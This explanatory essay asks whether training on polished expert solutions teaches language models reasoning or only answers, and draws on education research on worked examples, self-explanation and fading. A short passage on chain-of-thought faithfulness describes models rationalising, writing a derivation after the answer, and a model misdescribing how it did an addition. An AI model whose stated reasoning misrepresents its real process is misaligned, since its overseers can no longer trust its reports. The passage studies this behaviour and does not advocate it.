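# Does training on finished expert work teach a model conclusions without reasoning?

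## What is missing from finished expert work, and why might that matter for a model?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, an ability it learns from an enormous body of writing. Some of the most valuable writing in that body comes from experts, including textbooks, journal articles, court judgments and solutions to competition problems. Almost all of this expert work is finished. A mathematician who publishes a proof leaves out the approaches that failed, and often the small steps that a trained reader can supply. Machine learning researchers disagree about what a model learns from such material. It might learn to reason as the expert did, or only to produce the expert's conclusions, perhaps with a convincing derivation attached.

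There is much less dispute that the written record is incomplete. In *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalled spending weeks on some theorems and writing up only the last day's work. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues complained in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) that the datasets used for mathematical models pair a theorem with its proof and omit the stages in between, such as guessing at an intermediate result or looking for a counterexample. Textbooks and articles mostly omit those stages too.

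### How a model learns from text

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) explains the hope that a model has to do some implicit reasoning to predict well. To put a high probability on "408" after "12 × 34 =", a model needs either a memory of that product or some way of working it out, and training rewards both equally.

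This first stage, pretraining, no longer uses only human writing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists synthetic data (text generated by software) alongside internet text and other datasets in its description of how it trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. So a current model has been trained on much besides finished expert work, and it is hard to trace its behaviour to particular parts of that data. Later stages provide clearer evidence because researchers can choose the examples.

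The simplest later stage is supervised fine-tuning. Here the model trains further on chosen pairs of a question and a model solution, and learns to reproduce the solution token by token. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the usual formula. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the expert's solution, training minimises

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

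where p is the probability that the model gives to the expert's next token, given the question and the expert's text so far. Suppose a solution has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole solution then has probability 0.36, and training pushes that figure up. The sum has no special term for understanding. A token that carries the key idea enters it in the same way as a comma.

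Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, computes 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

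Such steps often improve the answer. Xiang and colleagues tested models on the expression (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. It simplifies to 1, yet GPT-4o and the then-current Claude never got it right when they answered at once. Both did much better on problems of this kind when told to think step by step. One explanation, which Xiang and colleagues favour, is that each extra token lets the model do more computation before it has to give an answer.

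### One multiplication, written three ways

A training example can record more or less of the work behind an answer. Here is the same sum at three levels of detail.

| Kind of data | What follows the question "What is 12 × 34?" |
|---|---|
| Answer-only data | 408 |
| Polished solution | 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. 48 + 360 = 408. |
| Process data | It should come out somewhat above 10 × 34 = 340. 12 × 4 = 48. 12 × 30 = 36. 48 + 36 = 84, far too small. The 3 stands for 30, so that product is 360. 48 + 360 = 408. Check: 340 + 2 × 34 = 340 + 68 = 408. |

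Supervised fine-tuning on each of these rows trains the model to produce different text. The bare answer trains it to produce only "408". The polished solution adds the partial products, so the model also practices splitting the problem up. Process data adds the estimate that exposed the slip, but it also includes the slip itself, "12 × 30 = 36", so the model learns a little of the error along with the correction.

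Textbook answer keys, marked multiple-choice tests, and tables of decisions without the case notes are all answer-only data. Most published expertise belongs in the middle row. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) treats both scientific and legal texts as the end results of thinking that does not appear on the page.

A polished solution can omit both the small steps that a human reader fills in unaided and the search that led to the solution, including backtracking, self-correction and abandoned ideas. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) gives examples of the omitted steps, such as phrases like "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and a geometry proof that takes for granted that a certain angle is acute.

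How much of the search a finished solution leaves out depends on the problem. The polished solution to 12 × 34 leaves out very little, and Xiang and colleagues grant that a textbook solution to a school algebra exercise shows fairly well how someone would find it. They contrast such exercises with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot, and contestants had to show that some starting position makes the line use every point as a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools from geometry and graph theory, which led nowhere, while the successful ones experimented with drawings. The written solution opens by choosing a line that splits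 the points into roughly equal halves. The use of this move becomes clear only later, so the solution's author must have had the whole plan before writing the first sentence. A model that learns to write such a solution from left to right sees the opening move without anything that would lead a person to it.

Records of how experts work are scarcer than the finished work itself. Education researchers collect transcripts of students thinking aloud while they solve problems, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers has posted videos of himself working on problems. Software agents (models that act through tools such as a web browser) produce logs of what they tried, but even these logs tend to be tidied before they are used for training. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that cleaned-up records of success leave out the failed actions and retries,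 where one could see which decision made the difference.

Models may already have picked up the polish of finished expert work. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that when language models continued transcripts of novices thinking aloud, the continuations were more coherent, wordier and more focused on the solution than what real learners said. The paper suggests that expert-written solutions in the training data could be the reason, but this is a guess, because the study did not vary the training data.

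### Imitation and reward

Reinforcement learning instead uses answers to score the model's own attempts. The model writes several complete attempts at a question, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one and returns a reward, say 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more probable. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final answer is right. The best-known case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that reinforcement learning could bring out reasoning without any reasoning traces labelled by humans. Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, likened the method to a person completing a puzzle by trial and error.

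Supervised fine-tuning and training with an outcome reward can start from the same file of questions and answers, which is why people confuse them. Supervised fine-tuning on that file trains the model to produce an answer such as "408" straight after the question. With an outcome reward, "408" is used only to check the model's final answer, so the model can write any number of steps first. "Trained only on answers" can describe either method, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other.

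Outcome reward also has weaknesses. An attempt that wrongly writes 12 × 30 = 36 but still reaches the correct answer, 408, earns as much reward as a flawless one. Mendes and colleagues note that a model learns nothing from a problem if none of its attempts reach the right answer, so the hardest problems may teach it the least. This is one reason to train on expert solutions.

Luv Verma, an engineer writing from experience with small training runs, says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, while reward from an automatic check teaches judgment (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* similarly warns that raising the probability of concise human solutions can lead to superficial imitation or memorisation.

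*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) directly compares imitation with reward in training models for abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of some evidence. Using the same starting models and pool of tasks, the researchers trained one copy of each model to imitate fixed written rationales and another with a reward for correct answers. The rewarded copy of Qwen3-4B did better on every new task, and the rewarded copy of a second model did better on 9 out of 11. This favours reward, though software had written the rationales, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

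What a model learns by imitation can limit how much it later improves through reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with few examples or unreliable rewards. A small Llama model made substantial progress only if it had first been trained with supervised fine-tuning on explicit reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on solutions without the traces was not enough, even after a large amount of extra pretraining.

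Training on finished work does not prevent a model from learning advanced reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians now use AI to discover and prove new results, sometimes doing in a day what once took weeks. But leading reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that expert text alone was enough.

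### Three claims inside one question

The worry that models learn conclusions without reasoning runs together several claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The model may have learned a brittle procedure, one that gives right answers on familiar cases but fails when irrelevant details change. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints a 2023 example in which a model correctly worked out that Jessica is 24, given that she is six years older than Claire and Claire will be 20 in two years. The model got it wrong once the question also mentioned the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can move accuracy by tens of points. The problem has shrunk on school arithmetic. In *Reasoning,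 Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems with altered names or numbers, and its accuracy with a chain of thought fell by only 1.3 percentage points. Tests for brittleness in recent models therefore need harder or more unusual problems.

The written reasoning may also not be what produces the answer. Reasoning is faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require it to identify the factors that mattered and how they led to the result, but not to list every internal operation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes information passing from the question through the reasoning to the answer. When the reasoning is unfaithful, some of that information passes directly from the question to the answer. In the extreme case, rationalisation, the answer comes first and the reasoning is constructed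 to reach it. Anthropic compares this to a student who gets a note with the answer before an exam and then writes out a derivation that never mentions the note.

A model can have one of these two faults without the other. For example, a model might solve every word problem by multiplying all the numbers in it. Given 12 boxes of 34 pencils, it writes "12 × 34 = 408", which is right. If the problem also mentions that the shop opened 5 years ago, it writes "12 × 34 × 5 = 2,040". The written line is faithful because it describes exactly what the model did, but the method is very brittle.

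Models can also reproduce the reasoning found in human text without using it to reach their answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. But when asked how it got there, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, which was not the method it had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

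This account came after the answer, so one might object that it was never a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues describe a case that avoids this objection. While calculating a triangle's perimeter, a model writes that the long side is 16, but a few lines later it uses 13 for that side and reaches the correct total. Following its written steps literally would have given a different result.

Missing reasoning steps harm a model only if neither it nor its developers can reconstruct them. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web text as a compressed record of the thinking behind it, and proposes training a model to reconstruct that thinking. Fortnow is more doubtful that this can be done for breakthroughs, since the mathematicians who make them can rarely explain where the idea came from.

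The two views may be less opposed than they look. It may be impossible to recover the route an author took, but finding one that works is often easy. Nobody can tell from 12 × 34 = 408 whether the writer added 48 to 360 or 68 to 340, and a learner can use either method. A usable route is much harder to invent for the windmill problem, even for someone who has the solution. Students face the same task when a textbook gives them a worked example (a problem printed with its solution) and leaves them to supply the reasons for each step.

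## What do students learn from worked examples, and what do the examples leave out?

A worked example is the classroom counterpart of a polished solution. *Learning from Examples*, a research review by Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), reprints a typical one about probability. A ballot box holds three red balls and two white ones. Someone draws two balls without putting the first back, and the student has to find the probability of drawing red, then white. The printed solution gives a probability of 3/5 for red on the first draw and 2/4 for white on the second, then multiplies them to get 6/20, or 3/10.

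The example shows every step but leaves out the reasons. The student has to work out that the second denominator is 4 because one ball has gone, and that the solution multiplies the fractions because both draws have to come out as described. A student who remembers only the pattern will go wrong if the first ball is put back, since the probability is then 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25.

### The worked-example effect

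In 1985 the psychologist John Sweller and his co-author Cooper published five experiments on how students learn algebra, which challenged many educators' belief that the best way to learn to solve problems was to solve a lot of them. The first experiment compared school pupils in Years 9 and 11 with university mathematics students. The more experienced students remembered equations better, and were better at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different methods. Sweller and Cooper concluded that skill in algebra depends on schemas, which are patterns in memory that let a person recognise a type of problem and recall how to solve it.

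The other four experiments tested whether students acquire schemas faster from worked examples than from practice. Students needed much less time to study an example than to solve a problem, and they then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, which held study time equal, students who had studied examples took about half as long on similar problems and made a fifth as many errors, according to *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, Matuschak's reading notes on the paper.

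These gains appeared on problems with the same structure as the examples, but students who had studied examples had no clear advantage on problems that differed even modestly. The worked-example effect therefore began as a finding about learning a procedure quickly. Later researchers asked when students also learn to adapt the procedure.

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies of students from elementary school to college. Students given worked examples did better in mathematics than comparison groups, with an average advantage of g = 0.48. This measure is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, the middle student in the worked-example group would outscore about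 68 percent of the comparison group.

Many studies compared worked examples with solving problems without any help, and van Gog and Rummel (2010) discuss the objection to this comparison in their review, *Example-Based Learning*. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments with a stronger comparison, a Cognitive Tutor, which is software that guides students while they solve problems. In the first, students whose version of the tutor included worked examples learned about as much as the others in less time. The second found the same time saving. *Worked examples are more efficient for learning than high-assistance instructional software* describes two classroom experiments in which students learned equally well from examples, tutored problems and ordinary problems but finished the examples much sooner. Examples therefore beat unaided practice, but their main advantage over good tutoring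 seems to be speed.

### Cognitive load theory

Cognitive load theory, which Sweller developed in the 1980s, explains the effect by the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. It has room for about seven items, and fewer when the person has to do something with them. A novice without a schema for a problem usually falls back on means-ends analysis, comparing the current state with the goal and looking for a move that narrows the gap. Suppose a student has to solve (a + b)/c = d for a. She sees that c is in the way and multiplies both sides by it, then sees that b is still there and subtracts it, which gives a = cd − b. She has solved the problem, but keeping track of the goal, the current equation and the possible moves may have left her little capacity to notice what kind of problem it was. A worked example removes the search, so she can study the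 solution instead.

The theory distinguishes three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself. To find a fault in even a simple electrical circuit, for instance, a student has to combine the laws of current and voltage with readings from several points. Extraneous load is effort that teaches nothing, such as a long search or switching between a diagram and a separate text. Germane load is effort that helps a student learn, such as working out why a step is valid.

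Researchers usually measure load by asking students to rate their mental effort after each task, on a scale from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). Van Gog (2006), in *Uncovering the problem-solving process to design effective worked examples*, the summary of her doctoral research, calls effort ratings and test scores coarse measures. A single rating also can't separate useful effort from wasted effort. If a new kind of lesson raises both effort and test scores, a researcher can call the extra effort germane. If effort rises but scores stay flat or fall, the researcher can call it extraneous. When researchers choose the label only after seeing the scores, the theory can fit almost any result.

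A questionnaire with separate questions for each kind of load might avoid this. Leppink, Paas and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of pairs of problems and examples on task performance*, found that answers did fall into three groups, both among 108 language learners and among 174 people at a statistics lecture. Students who reported more intrinsic and extraneous load also scored lower on the statistics exam. That is encouraging, although weaker students may have found everything harder.

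The finding that worked examples help students is better supported than the explanation for it, which is that they spare students' working memory. A language model doesn't have the same limits when it trains on examples. If worked examples help students only by sparing working memory, there is no particular reason to expect the same benefit for a model.

### Students who supply their own reasons

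Two students can learn different things from the same example. Atkinson and colleagues describe an influential 1989 study in which Chi and colleagues observed college students learning elementary physics. The students relied heavily on worked examples but often could not solve problems that differed slightly from them. Chi and colleagues attributed this to the examples, which left many steps unexplained. Students who stopped at an unexplained step and worked out a justification, which the researchers called self-explanation, did better on later problems. They also judged more accurately what they had understood and went back to the examples less often.

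In 1997 Alexander Renkl grouped college students by how they explained examples to themselves and found that two styles were associated with success. Some students predicted the next step and then checked their prediction against the page. In the ballot box example, such a student would stop after 3/5, predict 2/4 and read on. Others looked for the principle behind each step, here the rule for multiplying probabilities. Few students were good at everything, but one good habit could be enough. Most had neither habit and spent very little time on the examples. In *Learning mathematics from worked-out examples*, Renkl (1999) concluded that only learners who actively process examples gain much from them.

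The students who predicted the next step were doing partly what a model does in supervised fine-tuning. But the model predicts one token at a time rather than a whole step, and many tokens are easy to guess from the wording or from the format of similar solutions. A model can therefore become good at predicting an expert's solution without learning the reasons that a self-explaining student looks for.

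The observations by Chi and Renkl do not show that self-explanation causes learning, because abler students may do more of it. Experiments that train students to explain are better evidence. In a 1998 experiment on compound interest, Renkl and colleagues gave half the students about 15 minutes of training in self-explanation and trained the other half to think aloud. The students trained in self-explanation explained more, by about two standard deviations, and solved more transfer problems, which required them to apply what they had learned to new cases. Another team found that such training helped with algebra word problems but not with rearranging equations, perhaps because the equations gave students less to explain.

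It is less clear whether teachers should ask for explanations in every example. In the meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues, worked examples had a smaller effect when they came with self-explanation prompts, which are questions about the reason behind a step, such as why the second fraction is 2/4. The comparison was between different studies, so the prompted students may have differed in other ways. Van Gog and Rummel point out that self-explanation works only if students can produce good explanations, and many can't. That could also explain part of the smaller effect.

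Prompts can also ask students to recall material instead of giving reasons. *Retrieval Practice in Stepwise Worked Examples Improves Learning* (2025) found that students who got retrieval prompts while studying examples did better on a test a week later than students who got none. Scores were higher for students who recalled more during study, but not for those who studied longer.

### Printing the reasons with the steps

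If students often fail to supply the reasons, a worked example could include them, as van Gog, Paas and van Merrienboer (2004) proposed in *Process-Oriented Worked Examples*. They called ordinary worked examples product-oriented because they contain only the steps of a solution. A process-oriented example adds the principles that make each step valid (the "why") and the strategy an expert used to choose it (the "how"). For the ballot box, the why would include that removing one ball leaves four. The how might be advice to ask first whether the balls go back, since that determines the second fraction.

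They expected the additions to help most with far transfer. In a near-transfer problem, only the surface details change, so a memorised procedure still works. In a far-transfer problem, the structure changes too, and the student has to know which parts of the procedure still apply.

In *Effects of Process-Oriented Worked Examples on Troubleshooting Transfer Performance*, Van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer (2006) tested the idea on 61 students, about 17 years old, at three Dutch vocational schools. The students had learned basic circuit theory but had never looked for faults. In a computer simulation, each worked through six circuits with faults such as a broken resistor or one whose value had changed. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group solved the problems unaided, one solved them with the why and how information at hand, one studied product-oriented examples,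 and one studied process-oriented examples.

The added information included the principle that when almost no current flows anywhere in a parallel circuit, the break must lie outside the branches. It also included advice to measure again after each repair, because there could be a second fault. All the students then tried to find the faults in three near-transfer circuits and three far-transfer circuits, which had a new kind of fault or a new layout.

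Students who had studied worked examples did better on both kinds of test than students who had solved problems, and reported less effort during training. Adding why and how information to the examples raised students' effort, as the researchers had predicted, but students who studied these process-oriented examples did no better on the test than those who studied product-oriented ones. With only 14 to 16 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

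*Effects of studying sequences of process-oriented and product-oriented worked examples* (van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer, 2008) tested whether the information had helped students at first and then hindered them. In each of two rounds of training, students studied four examples and then solved four transfer problems. Some groups had the same type of example in both rounds, while others switched types. The main measure was efficiency, a score that rises with test performance and falls with the effort students report spending on the test.

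After the first round, students who had studied process-oriented examples were more efficient than those who had studied product-oriented ones. In the second round, students who stayed with process-oriented examples became less efficient than those who stayed with product-oriented ones, which fits the idea that the explanations had become redundant. The researchers expected students to do best when they switched from process-oriented to product-oriented examples, but these students did not do significantly better than those who saw product-oriented examples throughout. Van Gog concluded that training should start with explanations and drop them once students no longer need them, much as in fading, where teachers gradually remove the steps themselves.

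The two experiments give only modest support for adding process information to worked examples. The early gain was in efficiency, which depends partly on students' own ratings of effort, and it did not remain a clear advantage over ordinary examples. The reasons behind the steps could still matter, because these students already knew the relevant laws and some may have worked out the reasons for themselves after a few examples. The corresponding hypothesis for models is that explaining the steps helps most when a type of problem is new to the model.

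### Showing how someone finds a proof

A standard method solves the ballot-box problem directly, but proofs generally have no such method, so students need heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee success. A textbook can prove that opposite sides of a parallelogram are equal by drawing a diagonal and showing that the two resulting triangles are congruent, without explaining how anyone thought of the diagonal.

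In 2002 Kristina Reiss and Alexander Renkl proposed heuristic worked examples, which show the search for a proof as well as the proof itself. *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content* (Renkl, 2023) describes one about two fictional students, Nina and Tom. They have measured many parallelograms and found opposite sides equal every time, so Tom thinks this must always be true. Nina replies that they may have drawn only parallelograms for which it holds, and that their measurements are not exact. They decide to look for a proof. An example like this can run to ten pages or more because the students say what they are thinking throughout.

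The students in the story work in four phases. They explore a situation until they have a conjecture, turn the conjecture into a precise statement, and then look for arguments that might support it. In the last phase, they choose among these arguments and arrange them into a chain of deductions, which is roughly what a textbook would print.

Students seem to need help attending to the search. In a 2008 study by Hilbert and colleagues, students learned more when prompted to say which phase Nina and Tom had reached and why they thought so. Some versions of the examples also left gaps in the geometry for students to fill in. These gaps hurt learning, especially when combined with the prompts, and Renkl explains that they drew attention away from proving and towards geometry. Students who knew little geometry also learned less about proof. A record of someone's search is therefore of limited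 use to a reader still struggling with the subject matter.

Nina and Tom's search is also unusually orderly. Real searches contain mistakes, though it isn't clear that students gain from seeing them. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* combined 177 comparisons of examples containing errors with either correct examples or problem solving. The average benefit was small (g = 0.136), but it was larger when students got an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects for correct examples alone than for sets that included incorrect ones. If something similar is true of models, adding false starts to process data may help little unless the data also make clear what went wrong.

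### What experts leave out of their own accounts

An example's author has to get the why and the how from an expert before including them. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for doing this through interviews, observation and recordings of experts at work. Getting this information is difficult because a practised skill becomes largely automatic. Van Gog and Rummel cite evidence that experts work fast, skip steps and struggle to describe what they no longer have to think about.

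How much people report also depends on when and how researchers ask. Van Gog had people find faults in simulated circuits. In some tasks they talked while they worked, and in others they described their thinking afterwards, either from memory or while watching a replay of their own eye movements, mouse clicks and key presses. Reports from memory contained the fewest actions. People also mentioned more reasons and strategies when they talked while working than when they reported from memory, the opposite of what Van Gog had expected. With the replay, they reported more actions and strategies than from memory alone, but not more reasons.

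A published proof or report is usually closer to an account from memory than to a running commentary, and its author has also edited it for readers. Some of what experts do may not appear in any verbal account. When Van Gog compared the five most and five least proficient participants on one task involving a faulty circuit, the proficient ones spent a larger share of their first look at the circuit on a component closely related to the fault. Eye tracking detected such differences in attention, which people may not mention when they talk through their work.

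The claim that experts omit steps is much easier to defend than any particular percentage for how much they omit. Writers on training sometimes quote a single figure, but Van Gog and Rummel give none. To calculate one, a researcher needs a complete list of the steps in a task, which may mean combining several experts' accounts. If three surgeons together mention 20 steps in an operation and each mentions 8, each has omitted 60 percent. But some of the 20 steps may be alternatives to one another, so that no surgeon would use them all, and a researcher who divided the operation into larger steps would get a different percentage from the same interviews. A researcher also can't apply a figure for spoken accounts of surgery to written proofs.

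An expert's omissions don't always hurt the learner. In a 2001 study that van Gog and Rummel discuss, novices performed a task better after instructions from somewhat advanced people than from experts, but the experts' more abstract instructions seemed to help more on a new task. Physiotherapy students also learned to take a patient's history better from experts' examples than from advanced students'. Abstract accounts may leave out detail that a novice needs for the task at hand but keep what carries over to other cases.

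### What this predicts for answers alone

This research suggests that novices would learn poorly from answers alone. A student who sees only "3/10" has to search for a way to reach it, using the same weak methods as in ordinary problem solving, though they can check their work against the answer. Most students in Renkl's study did little to explain the steps they were given, so few would be likely to reconstruct a whole missing solution. Students who already know some probability should do better.

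The experiments described here did not test this prediction directly. Most compared studying worked examples with solving problems, rather than with reading answers. A student who attempts a problem and then learns whether the result was right is more like a model trained with an outcome reward. Supervised fine-tuning on answer-only data is closer to reading a list of questions with the answers filled in.

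Van Gog and Rummel review two findings that come close to the missing comparison. Kopp and colleagues taught diagnosis with examples that contained errors. The errors helped students who received detailed feedback but harmed the learning of those who were given only the correct response. This suggests that the correct answer alone may not be enough to fix faulty reasoning, though the students saw much more than answers. In two other studies, students tried to solve problems and received the full worked solution if they failed. They still learned less than students who studied examples from the start, possibly because novices cannot easily tell where their attempt went wrong.

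A correct answer can also fit a wrong rule. Someone who knows only that the answer to the ballot-box problem is 3/10 might divide the number of red balls (3) by the total number of balls times the number of draws (5 × 2), which also gives 3/10. The answer for a box with four red balls and two white ones would reveal the mistake, because it is 4/6 × 2/5 = 4/15, while the rule gives 4/12, or 1/3. More answers would rule out other wrong rules, but the learner would still have to find the right one among those that remain.

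## When does showing the steps stop helping students?

Worked examples prepare students for problems that come without a solution, so a teacher has to stop showing the steps at some point. Many lessons do this abruptly, by having the student study a complete example and then solve a similar problem alone. In a more gradual approach called fading, each new example leaves out one more step for the student to supply, until only the problem remains.

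Suppose a student has to find the total resistance of two lamps, of 20 and 30 ohms, connected in parallel (side by side) to a 6-volt battery. The solution has three steps, and the first and last use Ohm's law (current equals voltage divided by resistance).

| Stage | Step 1: current through each lamp | Step 2: total current | Step 3: total resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 amps; 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 amps | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 amps | 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 ohms |
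| 2 | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 amps; 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 amps | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 amps | Student solves |
| 3 | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 amps; 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 amps | Student solves | Student solves |
| 4 | Student solves | Student solves | Student solves |

In a real lesson each row would have different numbers, since otherwise the student could copy the missing steps from the row above.

The table shows backward fading, which removes the last step first. Forward fading removes the first step first, so at stage 2 the student would work out the current through each lamp and then read the rest of the solution. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) report that experiments have generally favoured backward fading. One possible reason is that a student who supplies the last step has just read everything that leads up to it, whereas in forward fading a beginner has to start the problem before seeing the later steps.

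### Fading compared with example–problem pairs

In 2002 Alexander Renkl, Robert Atkinson and colleagues compared fading with example–problem pairs, in which a similar problem follows each complete example. They expected a gradual shift from examples to problems to help because students need different things as they learn. Early on, a complete example lets students focus on the principles behind a solution instead of searching for one. Once they understand those principles, solving problems helps more because practice makes them faster and more accurate.

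Students who learned from faded examples did better on near-transfer problems, which have the same structure as the examples. On far-transfer problems, where the structure changes, the advantage was not reliable. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003) therefore combined fading with prompts that asked students to identify the principle behind each worked step. In two experiments, this combination produced medium to large gains on both kinds of problem. Taking over the steps one by one may be enough for students to learn a procedure, but they also need to know why the steps work to adapt it to a new kind of problem.

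Fading can also help when the examples are videos. *Fading solution steps and revealing the solution when modelling skills* reports a positive effect among university students who watched videos on how to calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of how well two raters agree.

### The expertise reversal effect

Fading is based on the idea that students need the steps less as they learn. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues found that the steps can become a hindrance. In a 2001 study, they followed trainees in mechanical trades who were learning about relay circuits, which use one electrical current to switch another. Inexperienced trainees learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but this advantage disappeared as they gained experience, according to the summary by Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006) in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based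 environment on electrical circuit analysis*. Other studies by Kalyuga's group found that learners who already knew a good deal learned more from solving problems.

This pattern is called the expertise reversal effect, although the "experts" are often students who know a little more than their classmates. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, Kalyuga (2007) uses "expert" for anyone who can do a particular kind of task fluently, so a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. Such experts typically skip intermediate steps.

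In Kalyuga's explanation, experts use knowledge in long-term memory to guide them through a task, and instructions can stand in for that knowledge when a novice lacks it. Without instructions, the novice must search for a solution. But a student who already has the knowledge and is also given instructions must relate the two, which takes up working memory that could have been used to learn something new.

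A student may already know a shortcut for finding the total resistance in the lamp problem, which is to multiply the resistances of the two parallel lamps and divide by their sum (here 600 ÷ 50 = 12 ohms). If she is given the worked example, she has to read about currents she doesn't need and work out why the two methods agree. For a beginner, the same steps may be the only method available.

But working out why two methods agree might be a good way to learn physics. Researchers using cognitive load theory can again classify that effort as useful or wasted after seeing the scores, so the reversal is easier to establish than Kalyuga's explanation of it.

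The most recent meta-analysis supports the reversal itself. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. Students with low prior knowledge did better when teaching gave them a lot of support rather than a little (d = 0.505), while those with high prior knowledge did worse (d = −0.428). Like g earlier, d is the gap between two average scores in standard deviations.

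If scores follow a bell curve, the average low-knowledge student given more support would outscore about 69 percent of similar students given less. The average high-knowledge student given less support would outscore about 67 percent of similar students given more. The negative figure means that knowledgeable students learned less from the more supportive teaching, though they may still have learned something from both kinds.

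The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies were done in primary schools. A teacher can't use the averages to decide when to remove a particular step, because knowledge and support both vary by degree and the studies did not use a common cutoff.

### How quickly to remove the steps

Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues looked for the reversal among 185 students in introductory engineering courses at Arizona State University. They used a pretest on circuits to divide the students into low-knowledge and high-knowledge groups. Within each group, they randomly assigned students to study an example and then solve a problem, to solve the problem before seeing the example, or to have backward fading. In all three arrangements, students had 12 steps to solve themselves.

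Overall, the arrangement made no difference. The average near-transfer scores were 11.39, 11.33 and 11.32 out of 12. But the effect depended on what students already knew. Low-knowledge students averaged 11.52 when the example came first and 10.76 when the problem came first. High-knowledge students did better when the problem came first, averaging 11.84 compared with 11.25 when the example came first. This interaction was statistically significant on near-transfer problems but did not appear on far-transfer problems.

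The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Almost everyone scored near the maximum, which left little room for one arrangement to beat another. The follow-up tests compared high-knowledge with low-knowledge students within each arrangement, and showed a clear gap only when the problem came first. They did not directly test whether low-knowledge students gained more from seeing the example first.

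Fading did not beat example–problem pairs even for low-knowledge students, who averaged 10.93 with fading. Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues suspected that fading had removed the steps too quickly for these students. Reisslein, Sullivan and Reisslein then varied the pace in *Learner Achievement and Attitudes under Different Paces of Transitioning to Independent Problem Solving* (2007). Their 235 first-year engineering students learned to calculate resistance in parallel circuits, with the same three steps as in the lamp problem.

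Slow fading removed one step every two problems, and fast fading removed one step every problem. A third group read the introduction and then solved every step of every practice problem. Each group again had 12 steps to solve. The maximum score on test problems with the same structure as the practice problems was 19.

| Prior knowledge | Slow fading | Fast fading | No worked steps in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
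| Low | 17.00 | 13.80 | 13.68 |
| High | 16.91 | 18.86 | 18.64 |

Slow fading worked best for low-knowledge students and worst for high-knowledge students, and both differences were statistically significant. Low-knowledge students who had slow fading did as well as high-knowledge students who had the same lessons. Medium-knowledge students did about equally well at every pace. Across all students, pace made no significant difference on average, so a study that ignored prior knowledge would have missed the effect.

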